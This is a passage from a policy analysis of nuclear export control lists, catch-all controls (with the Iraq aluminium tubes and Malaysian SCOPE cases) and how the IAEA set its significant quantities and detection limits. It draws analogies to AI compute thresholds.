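The NSG has widened the entry for frequency changers, the inverters that British officials worried about in the 1970s. In 1992 a device needed a licence only if it met four conditions: an output of at least 40 watts, operation between 600 and 2,000 hertz, distortion below 10 percent, and frequency control better than 0.1 percent. By 2023 the members had removed the distortion condition and the upper frequency limit, and had loosened the control condition to 0.2 percent. The entry can therefore now cover a device that holds its frequency to within 0.15 percent, which the 1992 version would have excluded.

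A large amount of ordinary equipment meets these conditions. According to a note in the 2023 text, suitable devices may be sold as generators, test equipment, power supplies or variable speed drives for motors. Some manufacturers have designed their products around the limit. Danfoss, a Danish maker of motor drives, restricts many of its models to 590 hertz and cites export control rules in its manuals. This is lawful and convenient for its customers, but it leads to a cluster of products just below the threshold. AI developers could similarly keep their training runs just below a compute threshold.

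The members narrowed the entry for pressure gauges. Enrichment plants need gauges that can survive uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas they handle at low pressure. The 1992 entry covered instruments that measured pressures up to 13 kilopascals, about an eighth of normal air pressure, with an accuracy better than 1 percent, if the sensing part was made of one of several corrosion-resistant materials. These included stainless steel and phosphor bronze. By 1996 the members had removed both materials and limited the entry to transducers, which turn a pressure reading into an electrical signal.

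They also clarified that a gauge with a longer scale needed a licence only if its error was smaller than 130 pascals, which is 1 percent of 13 kilopascals. A gauge with a scale of 100 kilopascals and an error of 0.5 percent can be wrong by 500 pascals, so it falls outside the entry even though its percentage error is below 1 percent. Pressure transducers were still on the list in 2023, and chip factories and other industries that work with vacuums use many of them.

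The table compares these entries with a few others.

| Item | 1992 | Later edition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon fibre | Specific modulus of 12.7 × 10⁶ m or specific tensile strength of 23.5 × 10⁴ m | Same in 2023 | Unchanged |
| Milling machines | Better than 6 micrometres, or two rotary axes | Same in 2023, plus any five-axis machine; some exemptions | Mixed |
| Frequency changers | 600 to 2,000 Hz; control better than 0.1% | 600 Hz or more; control better than 0.2% (2023) | Tighter |
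| Pressure gauges | Wide range of instruments and materials | Transducers only; fewer materials (1996) | Looser |
| Maraging steel, a very strong alloy | 2,050 megapascals | 1,950 megapascals (2023) | Tighter |
| Copper vapour lasers | 40 watts | 30 watts (2023) | Tighter |
| Aluminium alloy tubes | 460 megapascals; wider than 75 mm | Same in 2023 | Unchanged |
| Oscilloscopes | Limits on bandwidth and sampling speed | Removed (1998) | No control |

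The members gave industry relief in these entries by adding exemptions, narrowing the type of product or deleting the entry. They never raised a performance figure to keep up with industry, and they made several figures stricter. They could hold the figures steady because each one describes what a weapons programme needs, and those needs change slowly. A compute threshold lacks that advantage because of algorithmic progress.

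### Software keys, oscilloscopes and computers

A manufacturer can sell the same frequency changer in two versions, with software keeping the cheaper one below 600 hertz. The 2023 list therefore covers software and "encryption keys/codes" specially designed to enhance or release an unlisted device's performance to meet the listed figures. It has similar entries for high-speed cameras. The 1992 text covered software made for some of the listed machines but did not cover unlocking an unlisted one.

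A government considers "hardware and software constraints" when deciding whether a frequency changer meets the figures. A locked device can therefore remain uncontrolled while the key that unlocks it needs a licence. This depends on the lock being hard to break. The list also exempts software that its maker has released to the public without restriction, so a program released this way that removed the lock would probably not be controlled.

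The 1992 list had no limit on computers, so the members never had one to remove. Its definitions use the phrase "digital computer" only to help describe automated manufacturing equipment. Governments restricted exports of fast computers at the time, but under other rules.

Oscilloscopes, which display and record fast electrical signals, are a closer comparison with computing hardware. The 1992 entry covered digital models that took more than a billion samples a second and analogue models with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz or more. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1998) records that the members deleted the whole entry because of "developments in nuclear-related technology", but doesn't specify those developments. The entry had lasted less than six years. Laboratories and electronics companies needed faster oscilloscopes, and hobbyists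 can now buy digital models that take about a billion samples a second for a few hundred dollars.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

A parameter shows that someone could use an item in a weapons programme, but gives little indication of whether they will. The best-known example concerns the list's entry for aluminium. Since 1992 it has covered tubes with an outside diameter of more than 75 millimetres if the alloy is capable of a tensile strength of at least 460 megapascals. Under a technical note, "capable of" includes alloys not yet hardened by heat treatment, so a buyer cannot avoid the entry by hardening the metal later.

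In 2001 Iraq tried to import tens of thousands of tubes with an outside diameter of 81 millimetres, and Western intelligence services intercepted a shipment in Jordan. The tubes were made of 7075-T6, an alloy with a typical strength of about 570 megapascals that the aircraft industry has used since the 1940s. They exceeded the list's figures for both diameter and strength. United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from buying them for any purpose.

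American agencies disagreed about that purpose. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for artillery rockets, since Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket from the same alloy. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists. The national intelligence estimate of October 2002 nevertheless adopted the centrifuge explanation as its majority view. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the tubes to the Security Council as evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though he acknowledged that experts differed. In March, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.

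After the invasion, the United States and its allies set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for prohibited weapons. The group examined the rocket programme, interviewed people who had worked on it, and concluded in 2004 that the tubes were for rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee reached the same conclusion that year.

The entry worked as its drafters intended by flagging a purchase that deserved attention. Officials then erred by treating the tubes' match with centrifuge requirements as evidence of intent. Strong aluminium tubes have many uses, so the Energy Department's specialists had to examine details that the entry did not mention, such as the tubes' dimensions and Iraq's earlier purchases. Likewise, an AI training run above a compute threshold would give inspectors a reason to ask what the developer was building, but they would need information beyond the amount of compute to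 find out.

### How the members revise the list

The NSG has no secretariat or general budget, so its members keep the list current themselves. From 2010 to 2013 their technical experts carried out what the group called a fundamental review of both lists, which produced 54 amendments. The members then set up a standing Technical Experts Group, which meets when the NSG's Consultative Group asks it to. The experts can advise on whether to add or delete an entry, whether a parameter has become obsolete, and whether the list adequately accounts for a new technology.

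Their recommendations go to the Consultative Group and then to the plenary, the annual meeting of all 48 governments. The plenary decides by consensus, so any one government, including Russia, China or the United States, can block a change. The European Commission has proposed making it easier to add items to the European Union's own list when delays or disagreements hold up changes to a multilateral list.

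In a presentation to the NPT review conference in May 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) said that after the plenary it publishes the agreed changes on its website every year, and that every three years it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication. The three-year cycle produced the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) and *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), both published in November. The group also publishes some of its reasons. Its *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023), for instance, came with tables comparing the old and new wording.

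Each government decides whether to act on the annual notice or wait for the IAEA's version. Either way, a company's legal duties change only when its government amends its own regulations.

### How long a change takes

At their 2025 plenary in Cape Town, the members amended the entry for turboexpanders, which cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. The list includes them among equipment for making heavy water. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the members lowered the range of outlet temperatures "to reflect actual operational temperatures" and added machines that work with helium. Turboexpanders had been on the list since at least 1996, so the members took a long time to match the entry to how the machines run.

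The Nuclear Suppliers Group's website dates the resulting update to July 2025. The IAEA published it about nine months later, on 21 April 2026, in an edition that also contained the changes from 2023 and 2024. A government that waits for the IAEA edition would therefore have begun work on the July 2023 changes after 33 months.

The European Union updated its list in November 2025. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives the NSG's July 2024 edition as the basis for the nuclear changes, so they took 16 months to reach European law. By then the NSG had published its next update, and the new European list was a year behind it. The United Kingdom made its changes separately. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) announced amendments to six nuclear-related entries for spring 2025.

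Some countries have taken much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American controls on dual-use goods, issued a rule in 2014 that carried out decisions from 2005, 2009, 2012 and 2013, a delay of nine years for the oldest. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, was still asking companies for comments on the June 2013 changes when it published its *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* in 2015.

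A later American rule implemented decisions from the 2019 and 2022 plenaries, according to LexBlog, so the 2019 decisions must have waited at least three years. *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, mentions that the rule removed controls on certain columns used to make heavy water. The NSG seems to have dropped these columns on 23 June 2017, the date its list gives for a vacant entry in that category. If so, American exporters needed licences for them for at least five years after that.

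Delays of this length do limited harm when the figure describes a metal or a lathe, but they would matter more for a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which would amount to a 27-fold drop over one three-year publication cycle. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to drop to about 4 × 10²² FLOP to cover the same capability. Even in the nine months between the turboexpander decision and its publication by the IAEA, the required compute would fall by more than half.

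## Catch-all controls on unlisted items

The dual-use list is public and its figures are exact, so a buyer for a secret weapons programme can use it to choose goods that don't need a licence. If aluminium tubes need a licence at a strength of 460 megapascals, the buyer can order a weaker alloy. The buyer can also order goods that no entry mentions. A catch-all control covers both cases by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter or the government knows or suspects that the customer will put it to a prohibited end use.

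### From American rules to the Göteborg plenary

In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush extended the United States' existing catch-all rule for nuclear uses to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. Regulations issued the following year required exporters to get a licence for almost any product if they knew it was going to such a project, or if the Commerce Department told them it was. American officials have since used similar end-use rules for AI chips.

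European governments adopted a common catch-all control in December 1994, after difficult negotiations over how much national authority over exports they would give up. It was Article 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994), and later regulations have kept its basic structure.

The NSG's guidelines had no catch-all for another ten years. Until then, they allowed governments to control unlisted items but did not require it. According to a July 2004 US State Department fact sheet, the European Union proposed a catch-all, the NSG's Consultative Group agreed to it in March 2004, and the plenary in Göteborg, Sweden, adopted it in May. At the same plenary, American and British officials briefed members on the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had admitted that February to supplying other countries' nuclear programmes.

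At that meeting, the United States also proposed making the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear supply and stopping sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without working plants. Both proposals failed. The Arms Control Association reported that Argentina and Brazil had reservations about the first, Russia wanted to narrow it, and several members objected to the second. The catch-all was probably easier to accept because 22 of the 40 members belonged to the European Union and already had to apply one.

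Under paragraph 5 of the dual-use guidelines (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan*, 2019), national law should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". The paragraph does not specify what an exporter must know and leaves the details to each country's "domestic licensing practices".

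This catch-all is also narrower than the rule for listed items, because it leaves out unsafeguarded nuclear work such as a secret enrichment plant. A supplier that learned of an order for such a plant, but had no evidence of a weapons project, would have to argue that the plant was connected with one. The American rule avoids this problem by naming enrichment plants.

Export controls were also limited by their membership. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that month that the controls were "completely busted" because countries such as India, Pakistan, Malaysia and Israel could export without belonging to the system, according to *Transfer controls* (Anthony and Bauer, 2005). The UN Security Council had already acted on this problem on 28 April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member to control exports that could help spread nuclear,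 chemical or biological weapons and to establish controls on end users.

The resolution does not clearly require a catch-all. It defines the "related materials" that states must control as those covered by treaties and multilateral arrangements or included on national lists, so a government could argue that a good list was enough. Some governments went further. Israel's export order of April 2004, for example, prohibited exporting any item, listed or not, to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

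### What the exporter has to know

The European regulation of 1994 contained three tests. Each gave the exporter a different duty:

- **Told by the authorities.** The exporter needs a licence if it "has been informed by his authorities" that the goods "are or may be intended" for a weapons programme.
- **Aware.** If the exporter "is aware that the goods in question are intended" for such a programme, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
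- **Suspects.** A member state may also require notification from an exporter that has "grounds for suspecting" such a use.

The words "or may be" appear only in the first test. Officials can therefore act on a possibility, but an exporter has a duty under the second test only if it is aware of an actual intention.

The suspicion test is still optional, but it has become stricter. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, a member state that adopts the test can require a licence outright if the exporter suspects that the goods "are or may be" intended for a weapon. One British version excused an exporter that had made "all reasonable enquiries" and was satisfied that the goods would not be misused.

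American regulations define "know" broadly. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer it if a person deliberately avoids the facts.

Suppose a company receives an order from a trading firm in Dubai for two thousand machined aluminium parts. The alloy is not on any control list, and the buyer says the parts are for oil equipment. The table shows the outcome of the sale.

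| What the exporter learns | EU state without the suspicion test | EU state with it | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| The buyer takes back every drawing and will not identify the machine | No licence | Licence probably needed | Licence needed if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts |
| The buyer's engineer admits that the parts are for a nuclear weapons programme | Exporter must notify; authorities decide | Licence needed | Licence needed |
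| The authorities warn that the parts may be for such a programme | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The second row matters most in practice, since few buyers admit they are building a nuclear weapon. Without a suspicion test, an exporter that asks no questions is in a safer legal position than one that asks and gets a worrying answer. To counter this, the 2021 regulation sets an expectation that companies will screen their transactions for risk.

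### The factory at Shah Alam

On 4 October 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and seized five containers of centrifuge parts. The wooden boxes inside carried the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about thirty permanent staff. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an investigation report the following February. The report is detailed but defends the company at length, and the Taipei Times (2004) noted that SCOPE's majority shareholder was the prime minister's son.

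According to the police, the order came from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan. He offered SCOPE what looked like a contract for oil and gas components and sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to set up production. The company made 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit (US$3.4 million). The police identified nine types of part from the ship, totaling more than 25,000 pieces.

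SCOPE made the centrifuge components from 300 tonnes of aluminium, which it bought from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The police described the metal as "not controlled items", which is consistent with the NSG list's strength threshold of 460 megapascals. The two alloys used, 6061 and 6082, typically reach only about 310 and 340 megapascals.

The finished parts, by contrast, included casings and molecular pumps, which the suppliers' trigger lists covered if they were especially designed or prepared for gas centrifuges. Malaysia belonged to neither group of suppliers, and the police found nothing in its atomic energy law that covered the parts. The police also wrote that the NPT has no control over centrifuge components. That overlooks Article III.2, although the article would not have stopped a shipment without a national law to implement it.

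Everyone who spoke for SCOPE denied knowing what the parts were for. "We received the drawing for the parts and made it according to the drawing," the company said in The Star's *Scope parts were ordered for oil and gas work* (2004). A spokesperson told Energy News Bulletin that the company had no reason to suspect another use, because oil and gas machines need thousands of aluminium and steel components (*Scomi sullied Libyan nuclear scandal*).

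The police accepted this, but they also recorded behaviour that might have worried a more careful company. Tinner took back his drawings after each component was finished, and many staff said he erased the drawings from the factory's computer. He told them he was protecting trade secrets. He also had one consignment redirected to a different company in Dubai. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

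But the parts did not look suspicious. The police showed photographs of them to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear regulator and its nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge. A machinist at SCOPE would probably not have done better. The regulator thought the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components".

### What a catch-all would have changed

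A Malaysian catch-all that applied only after an official warning would probably not have stopped the shipments. American and British intelligence officers first briefed the Malaysian police about SCOPE on 10 November 2003, according to the police report. The last consignment had left the factory in August, and the ship had already been searched.

A rule based on awareness would have done no better if SCOPE's managers were telling the truth. The police believed that Tahir knew the real purpose, but he was the customer, not the exporter. A court would have had to decide whether Tinner's knowledge counted as the company's.

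The suspicion test offered the best chance. An exporter might have grounds to ask what the parts were for if a trading company placed a large one-off order and a consultant removed every drawing. But Tahir and Tinner had an innocent explanation ready, and SCOPE might have repeated it to a licensing officer who knew no more than the company did.

A catch-all control would have been more useful after the tip arrived, because it would have given Malaysia a specific offence to investigate. Instead, the authorities detained Tahir under a security law in 2004 and released him without a trial in 2008. In 2010, Malaysia passed a Strategic Trade Act that covers both listed and unlisted items.

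Europe's experience was less encouraging. Machine tools for the SCOPE factory came from Britain and France, which had applied the common catch-all since the 1990s. The police complained, with some justification, that most of the people involved came from European countries that belonged to the NSG. Those governments had the legal power to stop unlisted goods, but according to the police report, they and some of the companies that supplied the middlemen did not know the real destination.

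### Costs and enforcement

An exporter can check a product against a list but has no document to consult about a customer's intentions. A large company can pay staff to investigate buyers, but a workshop like SCOPE has to decide for itself whether an odd customer is a criminal or just secretive, and it may lose the order by asking.

The rules also differ between neighbouring countries. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) records that 16 of the 27 member states have adopted the suspicion test, including Italy, Austria and Sweden. Germany, France, the Netherlands and eight others have not. The 16 include Belgium, where Flanders and Wallonia have the test but Brussels does not. An Italian company could therefore need a licence for a sale that a French competitor could make without one. The 1994 regulation warned that such differences might divert trade.

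Catch-alls depend heavily on intelligence, because the authorities can warn an exporter only about buyers they have identified. Intelligence agencies may also delay a warning to protect a source or to follow a shipment to its destination. Tinner later said that he had tipped off American intelligence about the parts for Libya. A government also has to believe the warning. When the director of the CIA described SCOPE's factory as one of the network's largest, a Malaysian official told reporters that the agency's mistakes over Iraq had discredited the director, according to the Taipei Times.

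There is little public evidence on how often governments use these powers. The NSG publishes no count of catch-all refusals, and its guidelines only encourage members to tell each other about them. For exports in general, almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, according to the group's history, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026. The European Union publishes an annual report on its controls but allows licensing data to be withheld if it might help foreign suppliers take over a refused sale.

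Courts did convict some members of Khan's network. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in prison in 2008, and a Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012. These cases came after the whole network had been exposed, so they are weak evidence of how well a catch-all works against an ordinary suspicious order.

Supporters of catch-alls can accept most of these criticisms and still reply that buyers can use a list on its own to learn what to avoid. Tahir's aluminium supports this argument. The metal was well outside the controls, and governments could not have revised the strength figure to cover it without also covering window frames and bicycle parts. A catch-all lets governments leave such trade alone while keeping the power to stop a particular sale.

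A catch-all control also makes a narrow list less risky. When the NSG removed oscilloscopes from its list in 1998, its guidelines did not yet require members to control unlisted goods. They have done so since 2004. A laboratory can still buy an oscilloscope without a nuclear export licence, but a government that follows the guidelines should require a licence if it learns that the instrument is for a bomb programme.

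## How the IAEA set its significant quantities

Export controls apply to goods on their way to a buyer. Once nuclear material is inside a state under safeguards, inspectors have to decide how much missing material should worry them. Every plant that handles plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid has small discrepancies in its records, and the IAEA cannot treat each one as a theft.

The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 gives the aim of inspections as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but sets no figure for either "timely" or "significant". Carl Bennett, an American safeguards expert, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1977 that the negotiators had left technical points like these open because so many governments took part (transcript in *Briefing by Carl Bennett on Forthcoming Meeting of Standing Advisory Group*, 1977).

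### From a United Nations report to an advisory group

The best-known values are older than the NPT. They are estimates of the material needed for one explosive device: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kilograms of uranium-233, an isotope that forms when thorium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s traces them to a report on the effects of nuclear weapons that the United Nations Secretary-General issued in October 1967. The report also covered the security and economic consequences of acquiring nuclear weapons, but it was not a study of inspection.

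According to Bennett, Japan made an expert committee on safeguards one of its conditions for ratifying the NPT, because it wanted assurance that inspectors would treat it like any other country. Japan also wanted the committee to answer to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Director General objected, and the committee advised him instead. The committee, called the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), first met in December 1975, a few months before Japan ratified the treaty.

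Bennett was the American member, with ten colleagues from countries including Canada, Britain and India. The members served as individuals, with their governments' consent, and kept even national diplomats out of their meetings. But they were not wholly independent. The US Department of Energy paid Bennett's salary, and he met regularly with American officials to learn their positions, although he did not consider himself bound by them.

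The IAEA's staff were having trouble deciding what amounts inspectors should aim to detect, so they wanted SAGSI to work on the missing numbers first. SAGSI instead took up an annual report on how well safeguards were working, then turned to the numbers. In 1977 it recommended values for the significant quantity (SQ), the time within which inspectors should detect a loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

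SAGSI described its values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The IAEA then published its first safeguards glossary in 1980. The glossary's values for uranium, which Moore quotes, are still in use.

### An American cable

A cable that the US State Department sent to its embassies in October 1977 gives some idea of how governments arrived at such figures. It contained the values that the IAEA adopted, except that it listed 100 kilograms as an acceptable alternative to 75 for the uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (LEU). Officials had meant to send the cable before SAGSI's meeting in September. Because it went out afterwards, it may have reflected SAGSI's discussions as much as it influenced them.

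In *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, NRC directors Shea and Smith (1978) told the commissioners that the figures came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and that no formal study supported them. NRC staff had suggested writing one, but the other agencies wanted an official position in time for talks in Europe.

The staff also concluded that either the HEU figure was too high or the LEU figure was too low. The LEU figure was only three or four times the HEU figure, even though no amount of LEU can be used directly in an explosive. The staff worried that people would treat the loss of anything less than a goal quantity as tolerable.

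The cable's drafters and the NRC staff also disagreed over whether inspectors should have goals they could not yet meet. The drafters thought the goals should not be lowered to match current capabilities, because the gap would show where the IAEA needed more money and research. The NRC staff replied that a goal should be achievable by some foreseeable means, or it would discredit the idea of setting goals. They doubted that inspectors could meet the plutonium goal in any country with a reprocessing plant handling 100 tonnes of fuel a year or more.

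SAGSI may have had better analysis than that in the cable. But the IAEA acknowledged in its booklet that the goals could not be deduced "from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had also influenced them.

### The values and what they include

The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives these values:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
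| HEU (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| LEU (less than 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The plutonium value does not apply to plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope used in heat sources for spacecraft. Depleted uranium is the material left over from enrichment, and it contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

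For enriched uranium, only the uranium-235 counts, so the total weight of one SQ depends on the enrichment. It is about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and nearly 1.9 tonnes at 4 percent, a typical level for power reactor fuel. The 10 tonnes for natural uranium contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, which is close to the LEU value. The 20 tonnes for depleted uranium may have a different origin. The American cable used that figure as a cap on total weight because it was the amount of depleted uranium a state could exempt from safeguards.

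A state can likewise exempt a full SQ of natural uranium or thorium, but only an eighth of an SQ of plutonium.

The table has no value for neptunium or americium, two other elements that form in reactors. In 1999 the Board of Governors judged that neptunium posed a considerably lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time. The Board opted for only voluntary reports on these materials, and the IAEA wrote to 39 states to request the reports.

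An SQ is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for the material that a weapons programme would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacturing.

The values also assume that the builder is a beginner. In a 1992 paper quoted in Cochran and Paine's *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), Thomas Shea of the IAEA related the SQs to "the potential acquisition of a first nuclear explosive" by a state without nuclear weapons. The IAEA noted in its booklet that a state with very sophisticated techniques could build a weapon with less material, but it set such cases aside. Cochran and Paine think that was a mistake and would cut the plutonium and HEU values to about an eighth of the IAEA's figures.

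SAGSI kept the weights from the 1967 estimates but applied them to a wider range of material. The estimates were for plutonium with more than 95 percent plutonium-239 and uranium with more than 90 percent uranium-235. Inspectors apply the same 8 kilograms to almost any plutonium, including the plutonium in power reactor fuel, which has a smaller share of plutonium-239. They apply the 25 kilograms to the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more.

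The SQ has also become a way to add up different nuclear materials. In its review of 2019, the IAEA (2020) reported that it had designed individual inspection plans for 131 states with comprehensive safeguards, and that these states held 97 percent of the nuclear material in all such states "by significant quantity". A total by weight would have meant little, because a tonne of plutonium is 125 SQs and a tonne of natural uranium is a tenth of one.

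### How soon inspectors should notice a loss

SAGSI's starting point for deciding what counts as timely detection was conversion time, the time someone would need to turn a material into the metal parts of an explosive. The estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist, the workers have practised, and everything except the nuclear material is ready. They leave out transport and final assembly. The conversion times below are from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals are from an earlier edition that Cochran quotes.

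| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds and mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Under these assumptions, a state that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished weapon parts three weeks before the inspectors were due to notice. Cochran calls this gap "puzzling". He also thinks even a month is too short for governments to stop a programme by diplomatic pressure.

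The IAEA's booklet gives a practical reason for not matching the shortest conversion times. For a full inventory, the operator must stop production, clean out the equipment and put the material into a form that staff can measure. This often takes more than ten days, so a plant that did it every ten days would produce nothing. Most operators were reluctant to allow more than one or two full inventories a year. Between full inventories, the IAEA therefore relied on partial inventories, cameras and seals, and it kept inspectors on site continuously at some larger plants.

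When it published the booklet, the IAEA aimed to detect missing plutonium and HEU within two to three weeks. It later loosened this goal to one month. It can set longer detection times for a state it has found to have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. According to Cochran, inspections are less frequent than the goals imply, because the IAEA is short of money and member states resist.

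The IAEA used to evaluate its work at each facility every year against both the SQ and the time goal, so inspectors also had to rule out an abrupt removal between inventories. In practice, the IAEA gave more weight to the SQ than to the time goal, according to FDD (2017), an American think tank.

### What measurement error can hide

At a reactor, inspectors mostly count objects. A fuel assembly from an ordinary power reactor contains at most about half an SQ of plutonium, so inspectors can detect a loss smaller than one SQ by noticing that one assembly is missing.

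They can't do this at a plant that handles powders, solutions or gases. There they use a balance for each accounting period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Each term includes measurement errors, so the result is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything. The IAEA's model agreement therefore requires inspectors to state how accurate the result is.

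Statisticians describe the error by its standard deviation, sigma. In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false alarm probability below 5 percent. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect with 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms works out as follows:

1. When nothing is missing, the balance comes out above 1.65 sigma only 5 percent of the time, so inspectors can set the alarm there.
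2. If someone has removed exactly 1.65 sigma, the balance is equally likely to fall above or below the alarm level, and inspectors have only a 50 percent chance of noticing.
3. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the loss has to be another 1.65 sigma larger, which makes 3.3 sigma in total.

An alarm at this level leads to further checks, not an accusation, and the IAEA expected those checks to clear up most false alarms.

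Reprocessing plants are the hardest case. According to Cochran, spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 percent plutonium, and reprocessing plants fail to account for 0.5 to 1 percent of what passes through them. A plant that handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year therefore processes about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. If sigma is 1 percent of that, or 80 kilograms, the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect in a yearly balance is 3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms, or 33 SQs.

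| Fuel per year | Plutonium per year | Detectable loss, 1% error | Detectable loss, 0.5% error | Error needed to detect one SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tonnes | 800 kg | 26 kg (3.3 SQs) | 13 kg (1.7 SQs) | 0.30% |
| 100 tonnes | 1,000 kg | 33 kg (4.1 SQs) | 17 kg (2.1 SQs) | 0.24% |
| 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 264 kg (33 SQs) | 132 kg (17 SQs) | 0.03% |

At the largest plant, with a 1 percent error, a loss of exactly one SQ would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing is missing. Inspectors could therefore learn almost nothing about a loss of that size from the yearly balance.

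The calculation is simplified, and modern instruments can make many measurements with less than 1 percent error. But a large plant would need to reduce its overall error about thirtyfold, from 1 percent to 0.03 percent, before a yearly balance could reliably reveal the loss of one SQ. The IAEA publishes the accuracy it expects from each measurement method in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

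The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). It found that conventional accounting appeared unable to detect, with high confidence, the yearly loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a plant processing much more than about 100 tonnes of fuel. NRC staff had cited the same plant size in 1978. Japan was then building a plant at Rokkasho with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes a year, and the IAEA had not shown that it could safeguard a plant of that size to its usual standard.

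More frequent balances help inspectors detect sudden losses. If the 800-tonne plant closed its books every month, each balance would cover about 670 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kilograms, or just under three SQs. However, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a state can try to avoid detection by taking smaller amounts over a longer time. It also noted that the IAEA had not yet proved near-real-time accounting at a plant that large.

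Errors can also build up over years. Cochran and Paine describe a simplified fuel plant where 15 kilograms of plutonium a year get stuck in the equipment, and staff can measure that material only to within 10 percent. After five years, the equipment holds 75 kilograms and the uncertainty is 7.5 kilograms, almost one SQ. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had accumulated in the equipment by 1994. The operator had to stop work and clean out the equipment to find out exactly how much was there.

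Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities*, argue that the peaceful use of nuclear power relies on being able to stop bomb-grade material from going missing. The IAEA could not promise this at a large reprocessing plant through accounting alone. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, and they check that a plant matches its declared design, so anyone removing plutonium would have to get past these measures too. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that critics who looked only at measurement accuracy underrated safeguards, though it admitted that it was hard to say how much the other measures added.

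The IAEA had dealt with the problem partly by separating its detection goal, which remained one SQ, from the inspection goal for a particular plant. At a few plants handling large quantities of LEU, it set an inspection goal of up to five SQs. It considered this acceptable because anyone who diverted LEU would still have to enrich it or put it in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. That argument does not work for separated plutonium.

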